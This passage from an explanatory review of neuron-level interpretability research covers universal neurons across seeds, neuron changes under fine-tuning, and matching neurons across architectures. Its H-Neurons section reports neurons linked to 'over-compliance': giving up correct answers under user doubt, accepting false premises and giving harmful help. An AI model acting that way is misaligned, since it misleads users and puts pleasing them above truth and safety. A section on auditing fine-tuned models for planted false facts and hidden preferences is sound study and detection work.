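*Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation* (Bau, Belinkov and colleagues, 2018) and *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues, 2018) brought this approach to language. The two teams, which overlapped, hypothesised that a neuron is probably important for the task if neurons with the same behaviour appear in several independently trained models. They tested this mainly on translation models built from LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a sentence one word at a time, so their neurons are units of an LSTM's internal state, not MLP neurons.

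For neuron i in one model, Bau and colleagues computed

score of neuron i = the largest |ρ(i, j)| over every neuron j in every other model

where ρ is the correlation between the two neurons' activations on the same words. The bars mean that the sign doesn't matter, so a neuron that is always the exact opposite of i counts as a perfect match. Dalvi and colleagues used the same formula without the bars.

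The sign turned out to vary in practice. Bau and colleagues trained 18 models, three for each of six tasks: translating English into one of five languages, or simply copying it. One neuron in an English–Arabic model tended to be positive on present-tense verbs and negative on past-tense ones. Its closest counterparts in the three models of each kind were:

| Task of the other models | Correlation with the tense neuron |
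|---|---|
| English to Spanish | 0.56, 0.36, 0.22 |
| English to French | −0.69, −0.58, −0.48 |
| English to Chinese | −0.51, −0.30, −0.18 |
| Copying English | −0.33, −0.19, −0.03 |

The match was weakest in the models that only copied, a task that requires little information about tense. Chinese verbs don't mark tense explicitly, which may explain the fairly weak matches for Chinese. The neurons that two models share may therefore depend partly on the task each model performs.

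To test whether shared neurons matter, Bau and colleagues set neurons to zero and measured translation quality in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches human ones. In an English–Spanish model, zeroing the 50 highest-scoring neurons out of 500 lowered BLEU by 15 to 20 points, while zeroing the 50 lowest-scoring lowered it by 2 to 3. When Dalvi and colleagues zeroed their top 50, only 2.5% of the total, BLEU also fell by 15 to 20 points. Zeroing the bottom 50 lowered it by half a point.

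A neuron whose activation varies a lot might match neurons in other models more easily, and removing it might also do more damage. So Dalvi and colleagues also ranked neurons by variance within a single model. Fewer than 10% of the top 50 neurons appeared in both rankings, and zeroing the high-variance neurons did less harm than zeroing the ones that matched across models. This supports the hypothesis, at least for these translation models.

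### Excess correlation

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, applied the idea to MLP neurons. They used five copies of GPT-2 Small and five of GPT-2 Medium, which other researchers had trained on the same data from different seeds. They ran 100 million tokens through the models and correlated every neuron in one model with every neuron in each of the other four of the same size. GPT-2 Medium has 98,304 neurons, so comparing two copies involves about 9.7 billion pairs of neurons. Two such models produce about 20 trillion activations on this text, too many to store, so the researchers kept only running totals of the activations, their squares and their products, and calculated the correlations from these.

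A high correlation doesn't by itself show that individual neurons match. Both models process the same text, so even an arbitrary mixture of one model's neurons will follow a neuron in the other to some extent. To measure this, the researchers multiplied the activations of each layer by a random matrix, which replaces every neuron with a random mixture of all the neurons in its layer. They then searched for the best match among these mixtures:

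excess correlation = average over the other models of (best match among neurons − best match among random mixtures)

They called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5. Three made-up neurons show how the threshold works:

| Best matches in the four other models | Average | Average for mixtures | Excess correlation | Universal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80, 0.70, 0.75, 0.85 | 0.775 | 0.25 | 0.525 | yes |
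| 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.45 | no |
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.25 | 0.54 | yes |

The second neuron has better counterparts than the first, but random mixtures also match it well, so there is less evidence that the individual neurons correspond. The third passes even though one model has no good counterpart for it. This seldom happens with real neurons. Among universal neurons in GPT-2 Medium, the best match in the most similar model was on average only 0.105 higher than in the least similar one.

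Few neurons passed:

| Model | Neurons in all | Universal |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 36,864 | 4.16% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 98,304 | 1.23% |
| Pythia 160M | 36,864 | 1.26% |

Gurnee and colleagues also give a count of 1,253 universal neurons for GPT-2 Medium, which would be 1.27% of the model's neurons. They chose models with the same design and training data because these should be the easiest to match, and they expected less agreement between models that differ in more ways. They had no explanation for the high figure in GPT-2 Small, but suggested that larger models might have a smaller share of universal neurons. Size can't be the whole reason, since Pythia 160M has as many neurons as GPT-2 Small.

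### What universal neurons respond to

GPT-2's neurons add a constant, called a bias, to the dot product before applying the nonlinearity. In universal neurons the bias is usually a large negative number, so the neuron is inactive on most tokens and strongly active on a few. The readings of other neurons in the same layer roughly follow a bell curve. Universal neurons also tend to have larger weights than these other neurons, which suggests that they are useful, as it did for entropy neurons.

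We would expect this pattern from neurons that each detect one specific thing. But the measure may be biased towards such neurons. A random mixture of thousands of neurons tends to follow a bell curve, which is a poor match for a neuron that is nearly always off. Rarely active neurons therefore tend to have a low baseline, which makes the threshold easier to pass.

To sort the universal neurons into families, the researchers wrote several hundred automatic tests. Each test labels tokens by some property, such as containing a digit, and computes how much of the variance in a neuron's activation the label accounts for:

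variance explained = 1 − average variance within the two groups / total variance

Suppose 10% of tokens contain a digit. A neuron's activation averages 5 on those tokens, with a variance of 1, and 0 on all others, with a variance of 0.1. The average variance within the two groups is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. The total variance, which includes the difference between the groups, is 2.44, so the label "contains a digit" explains 92% of it.

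The most common families were:

| Family | What activates the neuron | Examples | Where it is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-token | One word or word fragment | The token "an" | First two layers |
| Alphabet | A single letter and, more weakly, tokens that begin with it | 18 of the 26 letters | A subclass of single-token neurons |
| Previous-token | The token just before the current one | A comma | Layers 4 to 6 |
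| Position | How far into the text the token is | Various patterns | Layers 0 to 2 |
| Syntax | A grammatical property | Negation, plurals, verb forms | Throughout |
| Topic | A subject or type of text | Places in Canada, medical abstracts | Not reported |

Some of these neurons are surprising because they seem unnecessary. A single-token neuron, for example, detects something the token's embedding already represents. But these neurons can make finer distinctions, with some responding to only some of a word's variants. The word "on" can be up to four different tokens, depending on its capitalisation and whether a space comes before it. The tests could only find properties that someone had thought to label, and topics are especially hard to label, so many interpretable neurons probably remained unclassified.

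### What universal neurons do to the output

Gurnee and colleagues also used vocabulary projection to examine the neurons' output weights. Almost all the universal neurons in later layers had one of three roles. A prediction neuron raises the scores of a coherent set of tokens and barely affects the rest; one promotes numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are usually years. A suppression neuron lowers the scores of such a set, for instance all tokens that contain an opening bracket. A partition neuron divides the vocabulary in two, for example by raising the scores of tokens that begin with a space and lowering the scores of those that don't.

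The researchers found that, in real text, the neurons that suppress years are active far more often when the next token is a year. They suggest that these neurons respond when a year is plausible but not certain, and that several neurons that promote or suppress the same tokens together give a better-calibrated estimate than any one would.

Other neurons act through attention. Many attention heads put most of their weight on the marker at the start of the text, which contributes very little to their output. In GPT-2 Medium, the median head's output vector for the marker is 19.4 times shorter than its average vector for other tokens. If a head gives the marker 90% of the weight, the other tokens have only a tenth of their possible effect, so the head is nearly switched off. Neuron 3594 in layer 4 suppresses a head in layer 5 in this way. Removing the neuron's contribution to that head lowered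 the head's attention to the marker and made its output larger.

### When universal neurons appear in training

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed five GPT-2 Small models through training. They saved the activations on 5 million tokens at 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 training steps, which are 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through, and measured the share of universal neurons at three thresholds:

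| Training steps | Excess correlation above 0.4 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

The share of universal neurons grows a little with training at every threshold, but the choice of threshold matters much more. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.4 roughly doubles the share, and raising it to 0.6 cuts the share by more than half. Any single figure for how many neurons are universal therefore depends on a fairly arbitrary choice. These figures come from comparing two models at a time, whereas Gurnee and colleagues averaged over four, so the 5.71% isn't directly comparable with their 4.16%.

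The share of neurons that were universal at the first checkpoint was already 83% of the share at the last. Most universal neurons must therefore have appeared in the first quarter of training, though the study can't show when in that quarter. Over 80% of universal neurons were still universal at later checkpoints, and in the last two layers the figure was consistently above 90%. By chance, only about 5% would overlap from one checkpoint to the next.

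Nandan and colleagues then set the universal neurons to zero, which changed the models' predictions substantially, especially when the neurons were in the first layer. They report that zeroing "all non-universal neurons" changed very little. This is unlikely to be right as written, because those are about 95% of the MLP neurons, and a model without them should barely work. They may have zeroed only a sample of these neurons, but the paper doesn't give a sample size. Universal neurons also have larger weights than most, so a fair comparison would zero other neurons that add equally large vectors to the residual stream. The result therefore only weakly supports the earlier findings on translation models.

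### Do few matches mean that models learn different things?

Two models can represent the same feature without having neurons that match. The finding that only 1% to 5% of neurons have a counterpart therefore doesn't directly imply that each model learns mostly its own features. Gurnee and colleagues drew a more cautious conclusion, that individual neurons are the wrong unit for studying most of what a network does, but this doesn't follow directly from the low share either.

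One way this can happen is that a feature has its own neuron in one model but shares neurons with other features in another. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, derive a formula for the resulting correlation. In slightly simplified form, it is

correlation = √(p × q)

where p and q are the shares of the two neurons' variance that come from the common feature. The formula assumes that everything else the neurons respond to is unrelated. Suppose model A has one neuron for each of four features, z₁ to z₄, and model B has four neurons that mix them:

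b₁ = (z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + z₄) / 2

b₂ = (z₁ − z₂ + z₃ − z₄) / 2

b₃ = (z₁ + z₂ − z₃ − z₄) / 2

b₄ = (z₁ − z₂ − z₃ + z₄) / 2

Each feature accounts for a quarter of the variance of each neuron in B, so the best match for A's first neuron has a correlation of √(1 × 0.25) = 0.5. With a baseline of 0.25, the excess is 0.25, and the neuron fails the test. But model B has lost no information. For example, z₁ is exactly (b₁ + b₂ + b₃ + b₄) / 2.

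Neurons can also fail to match even when each has a clear meaning. Model A might have one neuron for words in capitals where model B has three, for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* suggested that larger models split neurons in this way. If the three kinds are equally common and all fairly rare, each of B's neurons has a correlation of about 0.58 with A's. With a baseline of 0.25, all four neurons fail the test, although a reader would call each one monosemantic. The low share of universal neurons therefore doesn't refute Cammarata's claim that most neurons have one central concept.

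Some direct evidence suggests that models share features that no single neuron captures. Bau and colleagues compared neurons one to one and also used regression to predict each neuron from all the neurons of another model. Ranking neurons by one-to-one match tended to put those for a word's position in the sentence at the top, while ranking them by regression put more neurons for the word's identity there. They concluded that the models represent position with a few neurons but often spread a word's identity over many. Nandan and colleagues cite similar work that found that the features learned by sparse autoencoders aligned well across models.

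Models trained from different seeds can also be organised similarly, even if individual neurons have no counterparts. In all five GPT-2 Medium models, prediction neurons become more common from about halfway through the layers, and suppression neurons outnumber them at the very end. Gurnee and colleagues found largely the same pattern in five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

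Correlation can also overstate the agreement. Suppose two neurons are both active on "the", which makes up 5% of tokens in this example, and each is also active on its own separate 0.5% of tokens. If activations are either 0 or 1, the correlation between the neurons is

(0.05 − 0.055²) / (0.055 × 0.945) ≈ 0.90

The neurons look like near-perfect counterparts, but they share only their response to "the". Gurnee and colleagues often found several universal neurons in one model that seemed to be duplicates, including 105 for the marker at the start of a text, but few had nearly identical weights. They raise the possibility that these neurons, too, agree on common tokens but differ on rare ones. If so, the universal neurons also represent fewer separate features than there are neurons.

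*Complete or Sparse* predicts that if a neuron cleanly represents one underlying variable, other models trained on similar data should have a counterpart for it. The paper tests this by comparing each neuron's automatic interpretability score with its highest correlation with any neuron in another model. More interpretable neurons tended to have closer matches in GPT-2, Pythia 70M and TinyLlama, though the relationship was weaker than in image models. The test text consisted only of the 100,000 most common single words on Wikipedia, so the test couldn't show whether neurons that respond to context have counterparts, and it gives a lot of weight to agreement on frequent words.

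Models that differ only in their seed learn somewhat different things. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token predictions of such models using KL divergence. Early in training, the predictions became more alike, then diverged sharply, then slowly converged again. Larger models converged again faster, and the smallest never converged again. Predictions were more alike for frequent tokens and function words such as "the" than for rarer words and content words. Some neurons may therefore lack counterparts in other models because the models learned different things about rarer words.

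### Beyond small models

Dravid and colleagues matched neurons in much larger models, with up to about 30 billion parameters. They compared pairs of similarly sized models from four families, Pythia, GPT-2, Meta's OPT and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, on about 10 million tokens. They counted two neurons as a match if each was the neuron in its model that correlated best with the other. They set no minimum correlation, so the number of matches can't be compared with the 1% to 5% from GPT-2.

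The number of matches followed a power law:

matches = c × (number of neurons)^α

with α between about 0.5 and 0.7, depending on the families. If α is 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many matches, and the matched share falls to 40% of what it was. Over the full range, from about 40,000 neurons to 2 million, the share would fall to roughly a fifth.

To check for accidental matches, the researchers also applied the method to untrained models, and to trained models with one model's text positions shuffled. Untrained models had few matches, and their number didn't grow steadily with model size. Shuffling left only 20 to 100 matches. The matches therefore depend on how trained models respond to the same text.

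Matched neurons also seem to become more specific as models grow. In larger Pythia models, their output weights were more concentrated on a few tokens, while those of unmatched neurons showed almost no concentration at any size. Using one matched neuron from Pythia 6.9B to pick out JavaScript from code in several languages gave an F1 score of 0.98. An unmatched neuron that also seemed to respond to JavaScript scored 0.09, barely above the 0.06 for choosing at random. The difference is very large, but this comparison covers only two neurons.

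Dravid and colleagues explain the falling share with a theory based on superposition, in which a network has limited capacity to give features their own neurons and uses it for the most important ones. If the importance of the r-th feature is proportional to r^(−β), with β above 1, the number of features with their own neurons grows as the number of neurons to the power 1/β. The remaining features are mixed together differently in each model, so their neurons don't match. An α of 0.6 corresponds to a β of about 1.7, but the researchers didn't measure β separately, so the power law is only a weak test of the theory. The theory also assumes that the models share roughly the same features, so it can't be evidence that they do, although it can explain why shared features go unmatched.

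These comparisons don't show how the share of universal neurons changes with model size when only the seed differs. Gurnee and colleagues left that question open because training several large models from different seeds is expensive, and the families in the newer study also differ in design and training data. Gated neurons remain largely untested. Of the four families, only Qwen2.5 has them, and Dravid and colleagues always compared it with families that don't. Comparing two gated models would require a measure that ignores the sign of the correlation, like the one used for translation models, because the same gated neuron can have opposite signs in the two models.

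## Which neurons change when a model is fine-tuned?

Fine-tuning means training a trained model further, usually on much less text, to change its behaviour or teach it a subject. To turn a base model into a chat model, developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce example answers. Many then use preference training. In a common form, direct preference optimization (DPO), each training example has two answers to the same prompt, and training makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse one.

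Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, so every neuron keeps its number. Neuron 512 in layer 10 of a chat model is neuron 512 in layer 10 of its base model after more training. Researchers have to search for matching neurons when they compare models trained from different seeds, but here they can directly measure how much each neuron changed. Neurons with the same number may not have the same function, though, because fine-tuning could change what a neuron does.

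### Measures of change

| Measure | How to compute it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Weight similarity | Cosine between a neuron's weights before and after | Changes in what earlier layers send to the neuron |
| Activation difference | Average activation after minus average before, on the same text | Increases on some text that cancel decreases on other text |
| Rank correlation | Rank the neurons by importance in each model and correlate the ranks | Large changes in a few neurons |
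| Top-k overlap | Share of one model's k most important neurons that are also in the other's top k | Everything below the cut-off |

With n neurons, and d for the difference between a neuron's two ranks, the rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

These measures can give very different results. Suppose two models have 131,072 neurons each, and we list the 200 most important in each. Unrelated lists would share 200 × 200 / 131,072 ≈ 0.3 neurons on average. If the lists share 30, the overlap is about 100 times what we would expect by chance, but only 15% of the list. The rank correlation would still be 0.998 if the 170 neurons that left the list all fell to the middle of the ranking and the rest kept their order.

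Conversely, the top neurons can overlap completely even when the correlation is low. If the top 1% of neurons kept their ranks and the other 99% swapped ranks at random, the correlation would be only about 0.03. A low correlation may therefore come mostly from neurons that hardly matter.

### Which stage of training changes neurons most?

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, tracked neurons through the training of several open models, including OLMoE and Instella. They defined a neuron's importance on a set of texts as

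importance = √(Σ(p × activation)²) × length of w_out

where the sum runs over the tokens, and p is the weight that the layer gives to the neuron's expert at that token, or zero if it doesn't use the expert. For example, a neuron might have activations of 2 and −5 on two tokens where p is 0.5 and 0.2. If its output weights have length 0.5, its importance is √(1² + (−1)²) × 0.5 ≈ 0.71.

They computed the rank correlation between successive released models separately for each layer and each of 11 kinds of text. The medians were:

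| Step | OLMoE | Instella |
|---|---|---|
| Base model to SFT | 0.972 | 0.853 |
| SFT to DPO | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| DPO to final model | 0.999 | 0.998 |

SFT clearly changed the ranking more than the later stages did. In Instella, it also changed the ranking more than either of the two steps before it. But pretraining as a whole changed the ranking far more. The average correlation between OLMoE's first and last pretraining checkpoints (after about 20 billion and 5 trillion tokens) was only 0.337.

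The changes after SFT were also mostly inconsistent. Zhou and colleagues measured how importance shifted within each expert on two separate sets of documents. For Instella's last two steps, the shifts had median correlations of only 0.15 and 0.18 between the sets, so much of this change may be noise or specific to particular texts.

DPO could have greatly changed some of the most important neurons despite the correlation of 0.998, as the example with 200 neurons shows. The measure also ignores the sign of an activation, and it can't detect when a neuron starts responding to different tokens with the same strength as before. The researchers used raw documents, without the markers that separate a user's messages from the model's replies, so they could have missed neurons that changed only in conversations.

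Many small changes can also add up. Suppose preference training lowers the score of an insult by 2. It could do this by switching off one neuron that promotes insults, or by lowering the contributions of 2,000 neurons by 0.001 each. Either change would barely affect the ranking.

Specialisation can also remain stable while the ranking of neurons changes. For each kind of text, the researchers selected the most important 6.25% of neurons in every layer. At OLMoE's first checkpoint, the sets from two samples of the same kind of text overlapped by 71%, compared with 21% for different kinds. This gap stayed between 48 and 52 percentage points through the rest of training, although the neurons in the sets changed a great deal during pretraining.

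The importance measure picks out neurons that the models need. In six finished models, zeroing the 10% of neurons ranked most important for code reduced scores on two programming benchmarks to 0.4% or less. Zeroing a random 10% lowered scores by at most 16 points on any of nine benchmarks. But the researchers tested each model only on tasks that matched the neurons they had zeroed, so the result doesn't show whether the code neurons matter specifically for code.

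### Fine-tuning for medicine

Tanwar, Nathani and colleagues (2025) compared which neurons are active before and after a model specialises, in *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs*. They ran 100 million tokens of medical papers through the base, chat and medical versions of Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Phi-3.5 has no public base model, so they compared only its chat version with a medical one.

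The researchers counted a neuron as active if its gate reading was positive and wrote each layer as a string of ones and zeros. They computed the edit distance between two models' strings, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other, and divided it by the number of neurons. They describe the distances as small in all three model families, although the distances rose sharply in Llama's final layers. The medical models had about as many active neurons as the others, though the researchers had expected them to have more.

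Edit distance is an odd choice here because it ignores that the neurons correspond by number. For example, every neuron differs between the strings 10101010 and 01010101, but deleting the first digit and adding a 1 at the end turns the first string into the second, so the edit distance is 2 out of 8, or 25%. Counting the positions that differ gives 100%. Edit distance can never exceed that count, so it can only understate the change. The two measures are usually close when few neurons differ, so the conclusion is probably still right.

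The weights changed little too. The cosine between a fine-tuned model's weights and those of the original model was between 0.9975 and 0.9999. However, even a small change in weights can have a large effect on particular text. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.9975 differ by about 7% of that length. If a neuron's input weights have length 1 and the stream has length 64, a 7% change in an arbitrary direction typically alters the neuron's reading by about 0.07, but a change that points along the stream alters it by about 4.5.

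Tanwar and colleagues also concluded that fine-tuning adds mostly new directions to neurons' gate and linear input weights, but reinforces existing directions in their output weights. They based this on how much of the change in each weight matrix lies in the space that the original matrix covers. For the medical Llama model, the share was 28% for both kinds of input weights and 98% for the output weights.

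The shapes of the matrices can explain this difference. The gate matrix of Llama 3 8B has 14,336 rows and 4,096 columns, so its columns cover at most 4,096 of 14,336 dimensions, and a random change would have a share of about 29%. The output matrix has the opposite shape. Its columns can cover all 4,096 available dimensions, so almost any change would have a share near 100%. The medical result is therefore not evidence that changes to input weights are newer than changes to output weights.

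The researchers tested whether the active neurons matter by zeroing the 1% with the highest average activations in the Llama and Qwen models. Performance on medical benchmarks fell by 20% on average, and zeroing the top 5% lowered it by 63%. They don't report a comparison with random neurons or with other subjects, so these neurons may be important for any text.

### Tracing hallucination back to the base model

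Because neurons keep their numbers, researchers can link neurons to a behaviour in a chat model and then examine the same neurons in its base model. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, did this for hallucination, where a model states something plausible but false. They selected the neurons in four steps:

1. Ask the model general-knowledge questions from a dataset called TriviaQA, ten times each. Keep 1,000 questions that it always answers correctly and 1,000 that it always answers wrongly, without ever declining to answer.
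2. Have GPT-4o mark the tokens that state the answer, such as "Paris" in "The answer is Paris".
3. At each token, divide the length of the vector that a neuron adds by the length of the whole MLP layer's output. Average this over the answer tokens, and separately over the other tokens.
4. Train a linear classifier on these averages to distinguish the answer tokens of wrong answers from everything else.

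The classifier's training loss includes a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients, which drives most of them to exactly zero. The H-neurons are those with positive coefficients, so larger contributions from them make the classifier more likely to predict that the model's answer is wrong. The classifier for Llama 3.1 8B used only about 0.002% of the model's neurons, or roughly nine.

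The researchers then tested the classifiers on new answers, including answers to biomedical questions and to questions about things that don't exist, such as an invented medicine. The table gives the accuracy with H-neurons, followed by the accuracy of a classifier trained on the same number of random neurons:

| Model | TriviaQA | Biomedical | Invented things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 78% / 62% | 76% / 59% | 91% / 81% |
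| Mistral Small 24B | 81% / 61% | 70% / 53% | 87% / 57% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 77% / 62% | 71% / 56% | 72% / 57% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 84% / 65% | 72% / 62% | 96% / 58% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% / 56% | 66% / 53% | 43% / 51% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83% / 68% | 74% / 67% | 97% / 70% |

The H-neurons did better in every case except Llama 3.1 8B on questions about invented things. The classifiers were trained only on TriviaQA, so their accuracy on biomedical questions is fairly impressive.

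Random neurons are a weak baseline, however, for a set selected from hundreds of thousands. The penalty also tends to keep only one of several neurons that carry the same information, so a different set might predict hallucinations equally well. Questions that a model always gets wrong probably concern more obscure subjects, so some H-neurons could be responding to unfamiliar names rather than to the model making up an answer.

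Gao and colleagues tested what the neurons do by multiplying their activations by a factor between 0 and 3. They measured how often the model accepted a false premise, followed a misleading passage, abandoned a correct answer when the user doubted it, or gave harmful help. All four generally became more common as the factor rose, so the researchers concluded that H-neurons promote "over-compliance", a tendency to put satisfying the user ahead of truth or safety.

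The trend had exceptions. As the factor rose, Gemma 3 4B, for instance, abandoned correct answers more often at first, then less often. The researchers don't describe scaling random neurons for comparison, which would show how much of the effect would come from any disturbance of this size. General damage could make a model abandon correct answers, but it less naturally explains why a model would follow misleading passages more closely. The over-compliance account is therefore plausible but needs that comparison.

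To find out when the neurons acquired this role, they applied the chat models' classifiers to the base models without retraining. The classifiers gave a wrong answer a higher score than a right one well over 50% of the time for all six base models on all three datasets tested, and over 86% of the time on TriviaQA for both Mistral models.

They also ranked all neurons by how much fine-tuning rotated their linear input and output weights, from 0 for the most changed to 1 for the least. Random neurons would average 0.5. H-neurons averaged 0.97 in Mistral Small and above 0.58 in the Gemma and Llama models, so they changed less than most. The ranking left out the gate weights, which also help determine when a neuron is active.

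This is good evidence that the neurons could already predict wrong answers before instruction tuning. It is weaker evidence that they already promoted compliance, because the researchers ran the scaling tests only on the chat models. Fine-tuning could have changed how later layers use these neurons while barely changing the neurons.

### A changed neuron may not matter

Lee (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of LoRA-Adapted Language Models for Nuclear Reactor Safety Applications*, started from the neurons that changed most and tested whether they mattered. Lee fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on questions about boiling water reactors using LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights W and trains two small matrices, A and B, whose product is added to them:

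new weights = W + BA

For a matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, Lee's setting would train 16,000 numbers instead of a million.

Lee compared average activations in the last MLP layer before and after fine-tuning and selected the six units that changed most. Five had increased and one had decreased. Lee then zeroed them in the fine-tuned model and measured how closely its answers matched reference answers, using BLEU on a scale from 0 to 1:

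| Model | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.027 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.150 |
| Without unit 890 | 0.150 |
| Without unit 560 | 0.152 |
| Without unit 1066 | 0.147 |
| Without all six | 0.139 |

Removing unit 890, one of the most changed, had no effect on the score. Removing either of the two units that had increased most caused a small but statistically significant drop. Removing all six undid only 9% of the improvement. Much of that improvement may also be a matter of style, because fine-tuning cut the average answer from 71 words to 23.

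These units are probably not MLP neurons in the usual sense. Lee's code zeroes entries of the MLP layer's output, which has 1,152 entries in this model, while the layer has 6,912 neurons. All six unit numbers are below 1,152, which would happen about once in 47,000 tries if they were drawn at random from the layer's neurons. The experiment still shows that a large change in activation needn't matter much for the score, but it provides little evidence about neurons in particular.

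The same mismatch can easily occur with real neurons. As in attribution, a neuron's change shifts an output score by roughly the change in its activation times the score's gradient with respect to that activation. If fine-tuning raises one neuron's activation from 2 to 5 and the gradient is 0.01, the score rises by only about 0.03. If another neuron's activation rises from 1 to 1.2 and the gradient is 0.5, the score rises by about 0.1, although the activation changed much less.

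Zeroing that other neuron would lower the score by about 0.6, but most of that contribution was already present in the base model. To isolate the effect of fine-tuning, researchers can set a neuron's activation in the fine-tuned model to its value in the base model on the same text. If fine-tuning has made a model less toxic, for example, they could restore the base-model activations of a group of neurons that promote insults and measure how much of the toxicity returns.

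### Reading the change from the residual stream

When fine-tuning spreads a change over many neurons, the change can be too small to notice in any single neuron but obvious in the residual stream, where the neurons' contributions add up. Suppose 10,000 neurons each change what they add to the stream by a vector of length 0.01. The sum of these vectors has length 100 if they all point the same way, and about 1 if they point in random directions.

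In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), researchers ran 10,000 ordinary texts through a model before and after fine-tuning. They averaged the difference between the two residual streams in the middle layer at each of the first five token positions. They then translated the average difference into tokens, partly by vocabulary projection, and added it to the residual stream while the fine-tuned model generated text.

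The researchers tested 33 narrowly fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They had trained 20 of these on false facts and took the rest from other researchers. The differences often revealed the topic of the fine-tuning even though the texts were unrelated to it. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the top tokens included "Culinary". Another model had acquired a preference for cats from training data that consisted only of numbers. When the researchers asked it for a joke about a barista and a physicist and added the difference, it wrote about cat coffee.

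To check that they weren't reading meanings into the tokens, they gave the results to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it what the fine-tuning was for. Compared with agents that could only chat with the models, it did more than twice as well at identifying the general purpose and over 30 times as well at identifying specific details.

This method shows what a model was trained on but not which neurons changed, and the difference also includes changes made by attention layers. It may also work much worse on ordinary chat models. The researchers think the traces are a form of overfitting to training examples that all share a theme. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the trace, but sometimes also made the model learn the intended behaviour less well.

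## How can models with different architectures be compared through their neurons?

Corresponding neurons in a base model and its fine-tuned version have the same number. This isn't true of models that differ only in their seed, but their layers are the same size and they split text into the same tokens. Models from different families differ in both respects. Qwen3-8B, for example, has 36 layers of 12,288 neurons, while Llama 3 8B has 32 layers of 14,336, so some neuron numbers in one model don't exist in the other. The two models also split the same sentence into different tokens, so their activations occur at different points in the text. Models from different families can also use different nonlinearities. A ReLU neuron's activation is never negative, whereas a gated neuron's can be positive or negative.

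Researchers can match individual neurons between two models by running the same text through both. They can also compare whole populations of neurons, or apply the same test to every neuron in each model and compare the results.

### Matching neurons across tokenizers

When Bau and colleagues correlated neurons word by word in 2018, they noted that the method could also be useful for models with different architectures. Current models mostly work on fragments of words, and each family has its own fragments. Dravid and colleagues, who matched neurons between Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5, therefore aligned the text by bytes, the units in which computers store it. They kept only the boundaries that both tokenizers share, and averaged each neuron's activation over the tokens between them. With two made-up tokenizers, this might look as follows:

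| Shared span | Activations in model A | Average in A | Activations in model B | Average in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "rainfall" | "rain" 0, "fall" 6 | 3 | "rainfall" 5 | 5 |
| "stopped" | "stopped" 1 | 1 | "stop" 0, "ped" 2 | 1 |

The correlation is then computed from the averages, which lose some detail. For example, model A's neuron responds to "fall" and not to "rain", but after averaging it seems to respond half as strongly to the whole word.

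Gated neurons can have both positive and negative activations, so researchers need to split each one into a positive and a negative pole before comparing it with neurons in other models. Suppose a gated neuron has an activation of 1 on legal text, −1 on recipes, and 0 on everything else, and that legal text and recipes each make up 5% of the tokens. If a ReLU model has one neuron for legal text and another for recipes, their correlations with the gated neuron would be about 0.73 and −0.73. After the split, each pole would match its counterpart perfectly. Dravid and colleagues looked for the highest positive correlation without splitting neurons, so they would have missed the recipe neuron.

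A wider model also offers more candidates, which raises the best match that a neuron will find by chance. Suppose that correlations between unrelated neurons follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 0.05. For a neuron with no real counterpart, the expected best match is:

| Model searched | Neurons | Expected best match by chance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 36,864 | 0.21 |
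| Llama 3 8B | 458,752 | 0.24 |
| Llama 3 405B | 6,709,248 | 0.26 |

The increase is modest here, but many real neurons are nearly always inactive and occasionally very active. This makes high correlations by chance more common than they would be under a bell curve.

A baseline corrects for width if it searches through as many candidates as the real comparison does. For excess correlation, Gurnee and colleagues made as many random mixtures in each layer as the layer has neurons. In a wider model, the best neuron and the best mixture both have higher correlations because there are more candidates, so subtracting one from the other removes most of the effect of width. Dravid and colleagues shuffled one model's text positions, which also keeps the number of candidates the same.

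Requiring two neurons to be each other's best match still leaves many neurons unmatched when one model is much wider than the other. Each neuron can belong to only one such pair, so a comparison of GPT-2 Small with Llama 3 8B could find at most 36,864 pairs. That many pairs would include all of the smaller model's neurons but only 8% of the larger one's. Dravid and colleagues avoided this problem by pairing models of similar size.

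To see what the matched neurons respond to, they took the 20 examples that most strongly activated each matched neuron in Pythia, sorted them into five kinds of text, and divided each kind's share of the examples by its share of the corpus. For instance, code makes up 12% of the corpus, so if 24% of the examples were code, the result would be 2. As the models grew, code and mathematics became more common among the examples, and general prose and conversation became less common. Random samples of 1,000 unmatched neurons showed no such trend. All the Pythia models had the same training data, so more specialised training text is evidently not the reason that larger models share more specialised neurons.

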